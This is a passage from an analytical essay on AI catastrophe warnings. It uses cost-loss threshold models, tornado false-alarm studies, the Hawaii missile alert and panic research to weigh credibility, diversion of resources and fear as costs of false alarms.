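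Garfinkel acknowledged that he had cherry-picked his examples, so they are not the scored record that Grace wants. One commenter objected that anyone who develops new ideas will have a mixed record, and that most people with no failed predictions have made no bold ones. That is a fair defense of Yudkowsky's originality, but it doesn't support his probabilities, because a listener deciding whether the risk is 5% or 99% needs to know whether he tends to be overconfident.

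Because many AI warnings have no date and therefore cannot fail, the shortage of failed predictions is not much of an achievement either. Yudkowsky has repeatedly declined to say when he expects the catastrophe. He may not know, but without a date, listeners cannot hold him to account.

The critics' better argument doesn't depend on any date. Ball complains that nobody asked how Hubinger arrived at his figure, which seemed to have no basis. Marcus has never seen a sophisticated account of how a hostile superintelligence would kill every human. If these criticisms are right, the warnings are already misjudgments, whatever happens by 2036. To answer them, the warners would have to produce evidence and reasoning, and they have some. Jones wrote that there was no evidence of AI improving itself, but METR's study of Anthropic found that research there had sped up, probably in large part because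 of AI.

Mueller jokes that if everyone is still here in ten years, the alarmists will claim to have been "90 percent right". They would have no grounds for that. If Hubinger's estimate is read as a 10% chance of catastrophe, survival would favor a critic who had said 1%, but by a ratio of 0.99/0.90, or 1.1 to 1, which is weak evidence that the critic was right.

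## How false alarms reduce the response to later warnings

People may tire of false alarms, even when the warner had good reasons for each one. If a false alarm today makes people slower to respond to a warning next year, its harm includes some of the damage that the later warning fails to prevent. The amount depends on how much false alarms weaken later responses. Researchers have studied this effect mostly with weather warnings, and they still disagree about its size.

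### Roulston and Smith's model of compliance

In the simple cost-loss model, the villagers always come when the boy shouts. Roulston and Smith also considered villagers who come only some of the time. Let q be the compliance rate, which is the probability that people act on a warning. The expected cost of a warning is then

qC + (1 − q)pL,

because people who respond pay C and people who don't still face the expected loss. If q never changes, the best threshold remains C/L. But a forecaster who warns only when fairly sure gives fewer false alarms, and Roulston and Smith assumed that more people would then respond. They wrote this as

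q = w^λ,

where w is the warning threshold and λ (lambda) measures how intolerant people are of false alarms. If λ is 0, everyone always responds. If λ is 1, 10% of people respond to a forecaster who warns at a probability of 10%, and 60% respond to one who warns at 60%. If λ is 3, those shares fall to 0.1% and 22%.

The forecaster now has to choose between warning often and being believed. If the forecasts are accurate and their probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 100%, a threshold of w saves on average, as a fraction of L and compared with never warning,

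w^λ × (1 − w) × ((1 + w)/2 − C/L).

The first factor is the share of people who respond, and the second is the share of occasions on which the forecaster warns. The third is the average probability of disaster on those occasions, minus the relative cost of responding.

In the simple model, it is best to warn at the slightest danger when C/L is close to zero. But with λ at 1, almost nobody would respond to such frequent warnings, and the saving is largest when the warning threshold w is 1/√3, or about 58%. The British Met Office used a threshold of 60% for its early warnings of severe weather. Roulston and Smith suggested that imperfect compliance might justify this threshold, which looks far too high in the simple model.

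The best threshold still changes substantially when people are more tolerant of false alarms. The table compares two thresholds when C/L is 1% and λ is 0.2.

| | Threshold of 1% | Threshold of 30% |
|---|---|---|
| Share of occasions with a warning | 99% | 70% |
| False alarm ratio | 50% | 35% |
| Compliance rate | 40% | 79% |
| Average cost | 0.30L | 0.15L |

Under the simple model, the best threshold is 1%. Raising it to 30% nearly doubles the compliance rate and cuts the average cost by just over half, even though the forecaster no longer warns of many real dangers. This was the largest reduction Roulston and Smith found at this cost-loss ratio (C/L). When C/L was 10%, the largest reduction was about 30%, and when it was 50%, changing the threshold had little effect.

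### When a higher threshold gains little

Forecasters are seldom close to certain that an extreme event will happen, so Roulston and Smith repeated the calculation with forecasts in which high probabilities were rare. The gain from a higher threshold shrank, and for people very intolerant of false alarms it fell below 5%.

Suppose, for example, that the average forecast probability is 10%, C/L is 1% and λ is 3. By Roulston and Smith's formulas, the best threshold is then about 38%. Only about 2% of forecasts reach that threshold, and only about 5% of people respond to the warnings. The warnings therefore save less than 1% of the expected loss, whereas a threshold of 1% would save about 90% if everyone responded. But practically nobody would respond to warnings issued at 1%, so 38% is still the better threshold.

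Warnings about AI may be close to this case. Hubinger put the danger at more than 10% and Hinton at 10% to 20%. If they had waited until they were 38% sure, they would have saved their credibility for a more confident warning that they might never be able to give. A higher threshold helps most when the forecaster is often confident and the public is only moderately intolerant of false alarms.

Another weakness of the model, which matters for rare dangers, is that it bases compliance on the threshold, while people see only what follows the warnings. With evenly spread forecasts, a threshold of 38% gives a false alarm ratio of 31%. In the example with rare confident forecasts, the same threshold gives 52%, yet the formula gives the same compliance. Roulston and Smith acknowledged that nobody knew much about the true relationship. They added that one person's response may depend on what the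 neighbors do, so λ could not be found by studying people one at a time.

### Tornadoes and the people who ignore them

About three quarters of American tornado warnings are false alarms. If false alarms make people ignore later warnings, tornadoes should cause more casualties where false alarms are more common. The economists Simmons and Sutter tested this in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (2009) by comparing areas of the United States with different false alarm ratios, using casualties from 1986 to 2004. Where the ratio was one standard deviation higher, otherwise similar tornadoes killed 12% to 29% more people and injured 14% to 32% more. The effect appeared whichever area and period they used to calculate the ratio.

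This doesn't mean that forecasters should have warned less often, because a higher threshold reduces false alarms but leaves some people with less notice or none. Simmons and Sutter found that false alarms and lead times had about equally large effects on casualties, and concluded that sacrificing one to improve the other would not have saved lives.

Casualties are only indirect evidence of how people respond. In *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect* (2015), Trainor, Nagele and colleagues telephoned households after 17 tornadoes or tornado warnings between 2008 and 2010, usually within a few weeks, and completed 804 interviews about what people had done. They then compared those responses with the false alarm ratio in each person's county over about three years.

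People in counties with higher false alarm ratios were less likely to have acted. The coefficients imply that a ratio ten percentage points higher went with 18% lower odds of taking any protective action and 39% lower odds of sheltering rather than doing nothing. Trainor and colleagues called this the first quantitative evidence of a direct link between false alarms and protective behavior, but urged caution. Other factors mattered at least as much, such as having an emergency plan. Households without one had 54% lower odds of acting, as large a difference as for a false alarm ratio 38 percentage points higher.

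People's impressions of how common false alarms were did not predict how they responded to warnings, and were also inaccurate. About 65% of respondents gave false alarms one of the two lowest frequency ratings on a ten-point scale, although in most areas more than half of the warnings were false.

In *Cry Wolf Effect?*, Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019) did not find that false alarms made people less likely to act on tornado warnings. In the summer of 2016 they ran four online surveys of 4,162 people across twelve southeastern states. On average, about 87% of the tornado warnings in respondents' counties had been false, but respondents guessed less than 40%. The actual share of false warnings did not predict whether people had acted on a warning. People who thought false alarms were common were slightly more likely to have acted.

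The disagreement is probably not due to chance. Lim and colleagues found that the odds of acting were 3% to 6% higher when the false-alarm ratio was ten points higher, with margins of error that include a fall of at most about 6%. Trainor's estimate is an 18% fall, with a margin of error from 6% to 29%.

The two sides also give opposite advice. Lim and colleagues recommend that forecasters issue a tornado warning when they are undecided. Simmons told The Christian Science Monitor (*Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice*) that reducing false alarms has merit, because a tornado is more likely to kill people where false alarms are common.

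Other surveys have had mixed results. *False Alarms and Missed Events* (Ripberger, Silva and colleagues, 2015) linked people's trust in the weather service, and their stated response to future warnings, to how accurate they thought the warnings were. In a survey of 640 undergraduates by Jauernic and van den Broeke, the odds of sheltering fell by nearly 1% for each additional percentage point of false alarms that students believed they had experienced. Lim and colleagues found an increase of almost the same size.

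### Why casualty records and surveys can disagree

Whether someone dies in a storm depends on the storm and the building as well as on whether they took shelter. Places with many false alarms may also have fewer basements, or differ in other ways that a statistician can't fully adjust for. Casualty records can therefore make it look as if false alarms changed people's behavior when they didn't.

Death counts can also reveal a change that a survey would miss. Suppose that 20% of people ignore warnings in one region and 25% in another, and that everyone who dies had ignored the warning. The second region has 25% more deaths, which is within the range that Simmons and Sutter reported. But a survey of 400 people in each region would probably miss the difference. Surveys also leave out anyone who ignored a warning and died.

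Another problem is that these surveys rely on memory. Someone who spent a false alarm sheltering in the bathtub under a mattress for an hour probably remembers it better than someone who slept through it. If so, taking action makes people report more false alarms, which could explain the odd result in Lim's surveys even if false alarms don't encourage anyone to act. Trainor's team reduced this problem by calling soon after each storm, but only 11% of the households they tried completed an interview, and those households may have been unusually interested in the weather.

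The choice of region may also affect the results. About 30% of Lim's respondents lived in counties where every tornado warning in the previous five years had been false. People might respond differently to false-alarm rates of 50% and 70% but not to rates of 85% and 100%, in which case surveys in the Southeast would find little effect.

People also disagree about what a false alarm is. When Trainor's interviewers asked for a definition, 41% of respondents described a reasonable warning of something that didn't happen. Another 35% described a warning without good cause, and some of them thought forecasters were lying. About 7% meant a siren test or a malfunction. The official ratio counts all warnings without a tornado alike, but a lie may affect trust very differently from a reasonable warning that turned out wrong.

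The evidence suggests that false alarms reduce the response to tornado warnings in some places, but the effect is hard to measure and seems smaller than Aesop's fable "The Boy Who Cried Wolf" implies. Many Americans still take shelter after far more false alarms than the two or three that made the villagers in the fable stop responding.

### What experiments add

An experimenter can vary the number of false alarms while keeping everything else the same. The psychologist Shlomo Breznitz threatened volunteers with painful shocks and then canceled the threat. According to Nautilus' *Crying Wolf in an Age of Alarms*, he found that each false alarm made the warning system less credible.

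LeClerc and Joslyn (2015), in *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making*, tested whether false alarms change people's decisions. Students played the role of a company that had to keep a town's roads free of ice. Salting the roads cost $1,000 a night, and failing to salt before a freeze incurred a $5,000 penalty, so salting was worthwhile when the chance of a freeze exceeded 20%. A computer program advised the students, and the researchers varied how often it gave false alarms.

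Insurance Journal's *How ‘Crying Wolf’ in Bad Weather Warnings Erodes Public Compliance* (2015) describes two versions of a program that advised students when to apply salt. One recommended salt on 45 nights, 29 of them false alarms (64%), and the other on 56 nights, 38 of them false alarms (68%). Students with the second version trusted the forecasts less, followed the advice less often and made worse decisions. The researchers, LeClerc and Joslyn, described the effect as moderate. Slightly lowering the false-alarm ratio did not significantly improve compliance or decisions, and very low ratios made decisions worse. Adding the probability of a freeze to the forecast helped more than reducing false alarms.

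The second program's advice was also slightly worse. Following its 11 additional recommendations would have cost $11,000 and avoided two penalties totaling $10,000. Some students who ignored the advice may have done so because they reasoned well about it, rather than because they had tired of it.

Misses can damage trust too. In an online experiment by Katharina Hembach-Stunden and colleagues, described in Nautilus, people received ten seasonal forecasts and chose how much to spend on protection. Those whose forecasts often gave false alarms spent less than those with accurate forecasts. Those whose forecasts often missed extreme seasons spent more, whether or not they had received a warning, because they no longer believed forecasts of a normal season. Forecasters who withhold warnings to avoid false alarms can therefore lose the ability to reassure people.

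Residents of Carnation, Washington, stopped responding to evacuation warnings after repeated false alarms. In July 2020 a siren and a recorded message told them that the dam upstream had failed and that they should evacuate. Cars filled the roads, and one woman stood in her driveway expecting to drown. A crew working on the warning system had set it off by accident. Seven more false alarms followed within four years. Each time, the mayor drove to the evacuation site and waited, but found that nobody else was coming.

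Every alarm from Carnation's siren was false, and none was caused by an uncertain forecast. Mackie's briefing note *False Alarms and Near Misses* distinguishes a single false alarm from repeated ones, and says that if people understand why a false alarm happened, their response to the next warning usually doesn't fall. Hawaii's experience partly supports this. In 2018 the state mistakenly sent phones an alert about an incoming missile and took 38 minutes to correct it. At least one person told researchers he could never trust the agency again, but others said they would be better prepared next time.

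### Trust that rises and falls

Roulston and Smith treated intolerance of false alarms as fixed. *Impact of cry wolf effects on social preparedness* (Sawada, Kanai and Kotani, 2022) instead models trust in flood warnings as a number between 0 and 1 that changes over time. In the basic version, a correct warning adds 0.1, a false alarm or a missed flood subtracts 0.1, and correctly issuing no warning leaves trust unchanged. A town's readiness is the average of this trust and its memory of past floods, which halves every 25 years.

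In one of Sawada and colleagues' 1,000-year simulations, a series of false alarms over about ten years left the town so distrustful that a severe flood 12 years later did more damage than it otherwise would have, even though forecasters predicted it correctly. The best warning threshold was well above zero even when protective action cost nothing, because false alarms made later floods more harmful.

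The threshold mattered most in towns behind high levees, where floods were rare. Residents of such towns have few memories of floods to keep them prepared and few correct warnings to restore their trust. More accurate forecasts also made it more important to consider trust when setting the threshold. The best threshold was higher if people lost much more trust after false alarms than after misses, and lower if they lost more after misses.

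The simulations suggest another reason why field studies conflict. Near the best threshold, total losses change little when the threshold moves, because the harm from extra false alarms roughly cancels the benefit of extra hits. If a country's forecasters already use a threshold close to the best one, comparing losses between regions will reveal only a weak effect, even if false alarms do damage trust. Sawada and colleagues recommend following the same people over time instead.

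They also acknowledge that data do not fully support the rules for trust, and the basic version can't be right for tornadoes. If a hit and a false alarm change trust by equal amounts, trust drifts toward zero whenever more than half of the warnings are false. Most American tornado warnings are false, so they would have lost all credibility long ago, yet Lim's respondents estimated that about 65% of tornado alerts were accurate. Either a hit restores much more trust than a false alarm destroys, or people fail to notice most false alarms.

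### What lost credibility does to the threshold

The effect on a warner's decision can be calculated. Let k be the share of the response to later warnings that one false alarm destroys, and let V be the loss that those later warnings would otherwise avert on average. A false alarm then costs C + kV instead of C. If a hit still costs C and leaves credibility unchanged, Richardson's general rule for the threshold becomes

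(C + kV)/(eL + kV).

The table assumes a 20% chance that people will later need a warning about another, equally severe danger, so V is a fifth of eL.

| Later response lost through one false alarm (k) | Threshold if eL = 20C | Threshold if eL = 1,000C |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 0.1% |
| 1% | 5.2% | 0.3% |
| 10% | 6.9% | 2.1% |
| 30% | 10.4% | 5.8% |

Losing credibility raises the threshold by a much larger factor when the dangers are severe. If eL is 20C, the cost of the response alone sets the threshold at 5%, and losing a tenth of the later response adds only about two percentage points. If eL is 1,000C, the same loss multiplies the threshold by about 20. The cost of the response is then trivial, and the main reason to stay silent is so that people will still listen to the next warning.

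The tornado surveys give a rough idea of k. In a county where 7 out of 10 warnings were false, one more false alarm raises the ratio from 70% to 73%. By Trainor's estimates, this lowers the odds that a person takes any action by about 5% and the odds of sheltering by about 12%. Lim's surveys suggest it has no effect. Even with k at 12%, the threshold is 7.2% in the first column and 2.4% in the second, so Hubinger's estimate of more than 10% would still justify a warning. To raise the threshold to 10%, one false alarm would have to reduce the later response by 28% in the first column and 55% in the second.

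These results depend heavily on V. If a later danger of equal severity were certain, a k of 10% would raise the thresholds to about 14% and 9%. Someone who expects many more dangers from AI therefore has more reason to protect the public's willingness to listen.

### Whether the effect carries over to AI

A tornado warning expires within about an hour, and people can look outside to check whether a tornado came. The students in the salting experiment learned each night whether the road had frozen. Hubinger's warning does not expire until 2036, and many other AI warnings have no date. AI warnings therefore rarely produce the experience that made people distrust Breznitz's warnings, in which a threat clearly ended and nothing had happened.

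People can decide that a warning has failed even if it gave no date. Jones, for example, counted the undated 2023 statement on extinction among the industry's false alarms. Tornado forecasters, unlike people who warn about AI, have an official count of false alarms, yet the public's impressions don't match it. In Trainor's interviews, people who trusted their local forecasters more thought false alarms were rarer, though either belief could have caused the other. If opinions about AI work the same way, people who already distrust AI companies will remember more failed warnings than people who admire them, and warning more cautiously may do little to change that.

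Repeated warnings about AI have not obviously reduced their audience so far. Coxon's first post drew more than 100 million views, far more than similar earlier warnings by Leike and Sharma. This is weak evidence about compliance, because reading a post is easy and the timing favored Coxon. In Carnation, by contrast, fewer people responded as the false alarms continued.

Lower compliance also affects AI warnings differently from warnings to take shelter. A person who goes to the basement is safer whatever the neighbors do, so if compliance falls by a tenth, roughly a tenth of the benefit is lost. AI warners want a law, which needs enough support to pass and then covers everyone. A fall in support from 70% to 60% might make no difference, while a fall from 52% to 48% could defeat the bill. A smooth curve like Roulston and Smith's therefore describes political compliance poorly, because a small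 loss of credibility may do anything from no harm to a great deal.

People who doubt a political warning also have more time to check it. In Lim's surveys, 55% of people said that after a false alarm they would look for more information before acting on the next warning. Doing so can be fatal when a tornado is ten minutes away. A senator who hears a warning about AI can usually spend a month questioning experts, and the delay matters only if the danger is close. However, while nobody profits when people ignore a tornado siren, companies that oppose regulation have a reason to remind senators of every warning that seems to have failed.

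The largest difference between tornado warnings and AI warnings may be the number of people who issue them. The National Weather Service issues the official tornado warnings in the United States and can raise its threshold everywhere at once. Nobody has that control over AI warnings. Suppose that researchers, executives and campaigners have given 100 warnings, 95 of them false alarms. If one person had withheld a false alarm, the false alarm ratio would have been 94 in 99, which is still about 95%. A researcher who keeps quiet to protect the field's credibility therefore barely improves it, and gives up all the good the warning might have done. Roulston and Smith's advice suits a body that gives a large share of the warnings, or a group that agrees on a common threshold.

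A warner's own credibility is a separate matter. Coxon had no record of failed warnings for critics to use against him, and he can't resign from Anthropic again. If his later warnings will achieve little, V is small for him personally, and the first row of the table roughly applies. Someone who advises a government for twenty years has much more to lose from a false alarm.

A single false alarm can still do considerable harm to other people's warnings if it is famous enough. Nearly everyone who follows the news about AI heard of Coxon's posts, so their failure could damage trust more than dozens of obscure mistakes. Jones feared that talk of extinction would make people take AI-built bioweapons less seriously. If Jones was right, V should include the lives that warnings about bioweapons could save, which would raise the threshold for warning of extinction.

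Correct warnings can also increase credibility. People may listen more readily to a warning of extinction from someone who correctly warned of a smaller danger, such as a cyberattack.

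## Misdirected resources and panic as costs of a false alarm

A false alarm has costs even if everyone forgives the warner. These costs belong in C, and several critics of the AI warnings of 2026 thought they were large. To estimate them, an analyst has to list everything the warning changes and count each change once.

### What tornado warnings cost

Tornado warnings are a model for this accounting. *The Socioeconomic Impact of Tornadoes* (Sutter and Simmons, 2010) estimates the annual cost of U.S. tornado damage, deaths and injuries, and adds the value of the time people spend under warnings. From 1996 to 2004, the National Weather Service issued about 3,500 tornado warnings a year. The average warning lasted 41 minutes and covered a county of 98,000 people, for a total of 234 million person-hours a year. Sutter and Simmons valued each hour at the average wage of $17.42 for people with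 jobs and half that for everyone else, or $12.89 overall.

| Yearly cost of tornadoes | Value | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Time under warnings | $3.02 billion | 65.5% |
| Property damage | $1.07 billion | 23.2% |
| Deaths (59 a year) | $445 million | 9.7% |
| Injuries (999 a year) | $76 million | 1.6% |

By this estimate, the warnings cost nearly seven times as much as the deaths. They may still be worth it, because they are part of the reason so few people die. At the death rate of the 1920s, when the service issued no tornado warnings, tornadoes would kill about 960 Americans a year, a loss of $7.3 billion.

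The $3.02 billion figure overestimates C because it includes people who heard the warning but carried on as before. In a survey for Ugarov (2023), reported in *Lives Saved versus Time Lost*, 55% of respondents said they would take shelter and about a third said they would look for more information first. If half the people in a warned county respond, the cost falls to about $1.5 billion. False alarms are about three quarters of all warnings, so they would account for $1.1 billion of that. The estimate also depends on the value assigned to an hour. *The Time Cost of Tornado Warnings and the Savings with Storm-Based Warnings* values the same 234 million hours at $2.7 billion, or about $11.50 an hour.

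Ugarov estimated that the warnings are worth $96 million to $140 million a year after subtracting the cost of sheltering. They could be worth more if they wasted less time. In 2007 the Weather Service began warning only the area near a storm instead of the whole county. In tests this cut the warned area by 70% to 75% and still covered the people at risk. Sutter and Simmons put the saving at $1 billion a year. Similarly, an AI researcher who warns about one kind of training run instead of AI in general gives fewer people a reason to stop useful work.

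### Counting each cost once

For a warning about AI, the costs other than lost credibility can be written as

C = M + D + (S − B) + A.

M is the value of the work that people drop when they turn their money or attention to the warning. D is the value of the benefits that restrictions delay. S is new spending on protection, and B is what that spending is worth even if the catastrophe never comes. A is the harm done by fear. Each term is an average over the possible responses, so a ban that would cost $100 billion and has a 1% chance of following from the warning adds $1 billion to D. (All the numbers in this and the next four paragraphs are illustrative unless they come from a named source.)

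M is an opportunity cost, the value of what people give up because of the warning. Suppose the warning prompts a foundation to move $10 million from research on AI-assisted fraud to research on extinction, and the fraud research would have prevented $15 million in fraud. M is then $15 million, and adding the $10 million grant would count the same loss twice. If the foundation had already decided to stop funding fraud research before the warning, M is zero.

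A false alarm may divert little attention. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) reported that messages about extinction had not produced sustained mobilization. SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) describes an October 2025 poll of 1,770 American adults, in which 53% thought it at least somewhat likely that AI would destroy humanity. In the same poll, 85% of people who had used chatbots found them at least somewhat helpful. If people agree with a warning but carry on as before, both M and e are small.

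The case for a large D comes mostly from opponents of regulation. In *The AI Technopanic and Its Effects*, Weiss-Blatt, Thierer and Barkley (2024) argued that extreme rhetoric can lead policymakers to adopt strict rules that "could chill or cancel beneficial innovation". Their examples include Yudkowsky's call to shut down all large training runs. A proposal that nobody adopts delays very little, so analysts should weight each proposal's contribution to D by its chance of becoming law. A delay does less harm than a cancellation. If AI would have produced a drug that saves 10,000 lives a year, a six-month pause would lead to 5,000 deaths, while a permanent ban would lead to 10,000 every year. An analyst who has already counted the full value of those lives should not add the drug company's lost sales, because that value includes what patients would have paid for the drug.

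If laboratories respond by spending $100 million on security and prevent $60 million in ordinary theft, only $40 million counts toward C. If B is larger than S, this part of the response reduces C. Protection can also be a poor use of money when the danger is real. Sutter and Simmons calculated that a $2,000 shelter in every single-family home in Oklahoma would cost about $57 million per life saved. Shelters for mobile homes cost less than $10 million per life saved in the states with the most tornadoes.

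Some harms belong in terms of the threshold formula other than A. Lost credibility already has its own term, kV, so an analyst who includes that term should leave public distrust out of A. If a restriction in one country lets a less careful rival catch up, the warning averts less of the loss, which lowers e.

### Do extinction warnings distract from present harms?

Ball wrote in September 2026 that AI's real dangers already required urgent legislation, naming fraud, the generation of child pornography, violation of artists' copyright and deepfakes that subvert democracy. He also cited science policy expert Jack Stilgoe, who had said that claims about extinction may create a convenient smokescreen for such dangers, intentionally or not. Marcus likewise thought that a constant focus on the end of the world had made matters worse. In the formula, these views amount to a belief that M is large.

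Ball added that stories of doom shift the blame. Reporters wrote that the OpenAI model that reached Hugging Face had "gone rogue", which drew attention away from the company's security failures. If that reduces the pressure on companies to fix such failures, the harm also belongs in M.

*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) breaks the distraction argument into steps and questions each one. One version holds that talk of extinction increases hype and investment in AI, which distracts from present harms. But ChatGPT may have caused both the investment and the fear, and even if talk of extinction did attract investors, work on present harms would not necessarily suffer. The paper finds more merit in the complaint that technology executives resist regulation while advocating self-regulation, and accepts that this could distract from present harms.

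Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether reading about extinction makes people less concerned about harms such as bias, misinformation and job losses. They ran three preregistered online experiments between February and June 2024, with 9,300 participants in the United States and 1,500 in Britain. One group read five headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Other groups read about AI's immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that stylistic differences would not affect the results.

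Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing each kind of harm, how likely the harm was within ten years and how serious it would be. The table shows how much the existential headlines changed these ratings compared with no headlines. "n.s." means the change was not statistically significant after correcting for the large number of tests.

| Rating | First measured | Repeated in June 2024 |
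|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1 to 5) | +0.28 | +0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1 to 5) | +0.18 | +0.12 (n.s.) |
| Likelihood of immediate harm (1 to 10) | +0.36 (n.s.) | +0.07 (n.s.) |
| Impact of immediate harm (1 to 10) | −0.42 (n.s.) | +0.11 (n.s.) |

Only one rating of immediate harm fell, though the ratings should have fallen in general if the headlines had distracted people. The drop was 0.42 points on a ten-point scale. It narrowly missed statistical significance, and the larger experiment in June did not reproduce it. In all groups, participants considered AI more capable of causing immediate harm than existential harm, and more likely to do so.

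This is good evidence that reading about extinction does not make people care less about present harms, at least straight afterwards. It is much weaker evidence about budgets and legislation, because legislatures have limited time and foundations have limited money, while a participant can rate every danger as serious. The researchers also chose what each group read, so they could not test whether editors drop stories about fraud to make room for stories about extinction. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review, likewise concludes that the experiments count against distraction in individuals but leave open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

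Events in 2023 offer a rough check on whether warnings of extinction divert officials from present harms. Such warnings multiplied that spring, yet President Biden's executive order in October still covered fraud, bias, privacy and the effects of AI on workers. But a few days later, the British government held a summit on AI safety that concentrated on the dangers of the most advanced models. Neither event shows what officials would have done without the warnings. A warner can therefore assume that little public concern will move away from present harms, but should allow a wide range for the effect on laws and grants.

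### How rare panic is

Officials often worry that a warning will cause panic. Sociologists have studied how people behave in disasters since the 1950s and have seldom found panic. In *The Sociology of Panic* (Quarantelli, 2001), panic mainly means either extreme, groundless fear or flight in which people abandon even their strongest duties, such as caring for their own children. Quarantelli reported that most scholars think panic is rare and brief and usually involves only a handful of people. According to *Panic* (Clarke, 2002), he told Clarke that nearly 700 field studies had found only "a very few marginal instances". *Panic Flight in the Social Sciences of Disasters* (Aguirre, 2025) also concluded that people rarely flee in panic during disasters.

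News media seem to have greatly exaggerated some famous panics. When American radio broadcast a drama about an invasion from Mars in 1938, only about 12% of the audience thought it might be news, and the accounts of people fleeing came from sensational press reports. Decades later, a Swedish station broadcast a fictitious bulletin about an accident at a nuclear plant, and within an hour other media were reporting widespread panic. A survey later found that fewer than 10% of listeners had believed the bulletin, fewer than 1% had acted on it and none had fled.

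Quarantelli also noted that people flee only if they think they can escape. Miners trapped by a collapse don't panic, because they see no way out. People warned that AI may kill everyone within ten years would have nowhere to go, so the warning is unlikely to cause mass flight.

Too little alarm can be worse than too much. In 1977 a fire at the Beverly Hills Supper Club in Kentucky killed 165 people. Clarke thought panic had probably caused none of the deaths, and that more people would have got out if they had felt urgency sooner. During the nuclear accident at Three Mile Island, the utility's representatives tried to limit panic by not telling the public how serious the situation was. Officials who overestimate panic set A too high, which makes their warning threshold too high.

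This research is mostly about sudden physical dangers. Aguirre distinguishes panicked flight from moral panic, in which people demand action against a group they see as dangerous, often without good reason. Weiss-Blatt and her co-authors use "technopanic" for intense public and political reactions to a new technology. A technopanic over AI is more plausible than a stampede, but its main cost would be bad laws, which D already includes.

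### The Hawaii missile alert

Hawaii's false missile alert of January 2018 is a closer test of how people react to a warning of imminent death. The message told everyone to seek immediate shelter and said it was not a drill. The University of Georgia's *Don't panic* describes a survey of residents in which most said they had looked for more information before taking shelter. They checked news sites and social media, and watched what others were doing.

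In *The Hawaii nuclear alert*, Gissing and Avci (2018) analyzed media interviews with 207 people who had received the warning. Of these, 51 described themselves as fearful, 21 as panicked and 13 as calm. Most of the interviewees (136) had done something sensible, such as sheltering in the building they were in or calling their families. Twenty-five had seen other people running, but running indoors is a reasonable response to a missile. Journalists prefer dramatic stories, so these interviews probably exaggerate the panic.

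UC Irvine's *Tweets show lingering fear after Hawaii’s false missile alert* reports a study of 1.2 million tweets by 14,830 people, posted from six weeks before the alert to 18 days after it. The anxiety expressed in them rose by 3.4% every 15 minutes, or about 9% over the 38 minutes before the correction. In some people it stayed high for at least two days. DeYoung, Sutton and colleagues (2019) also found lingering symptoms of traumatic stress in *Death was not in the agenda for the day*.

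Murthy, Krishna and colleagues (2019), in *Public Health Emergency Risk Communication and Social Media Reactions*, read 14,530 tweets from the morning of the alert. During the alert, people expressed fear, but they also tried to make sense of the message, check it and pass it on. After the correction, they began to blame the authorities and ask how they could trust the next alert. Only the fear belongs in A, because the mistrust is a loss of credibility.

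### Anxiety about AI

Nobody can correct a false warning about AI within 38 minutes, so any anxiety it causes could last for years. Such anxiety seems to be common. Thriveworks, which sells therapy, published a *Survey* (2026) in September that found one in four Americans felt anxious about AI. The following month, *AI anxiety has entered the therapy chat* (Coleman, 2026) reported that more people were raising the subject with their therapists.

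Much of this anxiety may have little to do with extinction. *Translation and validation of the artificial intelligence anxiety scale in German* reports a January 2025 survey of 3,270 adults in Germany. Their average score was 69.6 on a scale from 21 to 147, below the midpoint of 84. The scale measures fear of how AI will change one's own life, so someone could score high because they expect to lose their job. *Artificial intelligence anxiety*, a psychiatric review, treats fear for humanity's survival as a separate category and suggests that warnings from prominent experts may strengthen it.

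None of these sources shows how much distress a particular warning adds. Eleven months before Coxon's posts, more than half of Americans already thought AI was likely to destroy humanity, and A should include only the extra fear that a new warning causes. To measure that, researchers would have to question the same people before and after a warning.

### A worked range for C

In an example with purely illustrative numbers, a researcher suspects that AI will cause a disaster that kills a million people. If each life is valued at $10 million, the loss, L, is $10 trillion. A public warning would raise the chance of a one-year restriction on advanced AI by two percentage points, and the restriction would avert a quarter of the loss. Then e is 0.02 × 0.25, or 0.005, and eL is $50 billion.

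The restriction would delay benefits worth between $10 billion and $500 billion. If the warning has a 2% chance of causing the restriction, D is between $0.2 billion and $10 billion. The low estimate for A assumes that 10 million people each lose an hour to worry, valued at $13 an hour. The high estimate assumes that 50 million people each lose four hours, in total nearly as much time as Americans spent under tornado warnings in a year. The last column shows the threshold when one component is at its high estimate and the others are at their low estimates.

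| Component | Low | High | Threshold if only this is high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work dropped (M) | $0.05 billion | $1 billion | 2.6% |
| Benefits delayed (D) | $0.2 billion | $10 billion | 20% |
| Security spending minus its other benefits (S − B) | −$0.05 billion | $0.9 billion | 2.6% |
| Fear (A) | $0.13 billion | $2.6 billion | 5.6% |
| **Total (C)** | **$0.33 billion** | **$14.5 billion** | |

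The threshold is 0.7% if every cost component is low and 29% if every one is high, before adding anything for lost credibility. The threshold depends most on the value of the delayed benefits. Someone who thinks the disaster is 5% likely should warn if the restriction would delay $10 billion worth of benefits and the other costs are low, but not if it would delay $500 billion worth. The distraction objection matters less, because $1 billion worth of neglected work on present harms raises the threshold only to 2.6%. If the researcher loses $1 million in salary, that adds only 0.002 percentage points.

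If the danger were human extinction, L would be about 8,000 times larger, counting only people alive today at the same value per life. Even if every component of C were at its high value, the threshold would be about 0.004%. Uncertainty about C therefore matters much more for disasters that kill thousands or millions of people than for extinction.

The ranking of the components also depends on how likely the warning is to change policy. Suppose it raises the chance of a restriction by only 0.2 percentage points but frightens just as many people. Both eL and D fall by 90%, while the other costs stay the same. Fear is then the largest component under both the low and high estimates. The threshold is 3% with the low estimates. With the high estimates, C exceeds eL, so no probability would justify the warning. The researcher could improve the case for warning by asking for a specific law that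 officials might pass, which would raise e without necessarily frightening more people.

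## Why researchers and laboratories may set the wrong threshold

The thresholds calculated so far are based on the harms and benefits of a warning to everyone. The researcher or company that decides whether to warn experiences only some of these, so the best threshold for that researcher or company can be far from the best one for society.

### What a warner stands to gain or lose

Suppose that a researcher gains r in reputation after warning of a danger that appears, and loses b after warning of one that does not. Silence changes nothing. A warning then gains pr on average and loses (1 − p)b, so a researcher who cares only about reputation should warn when

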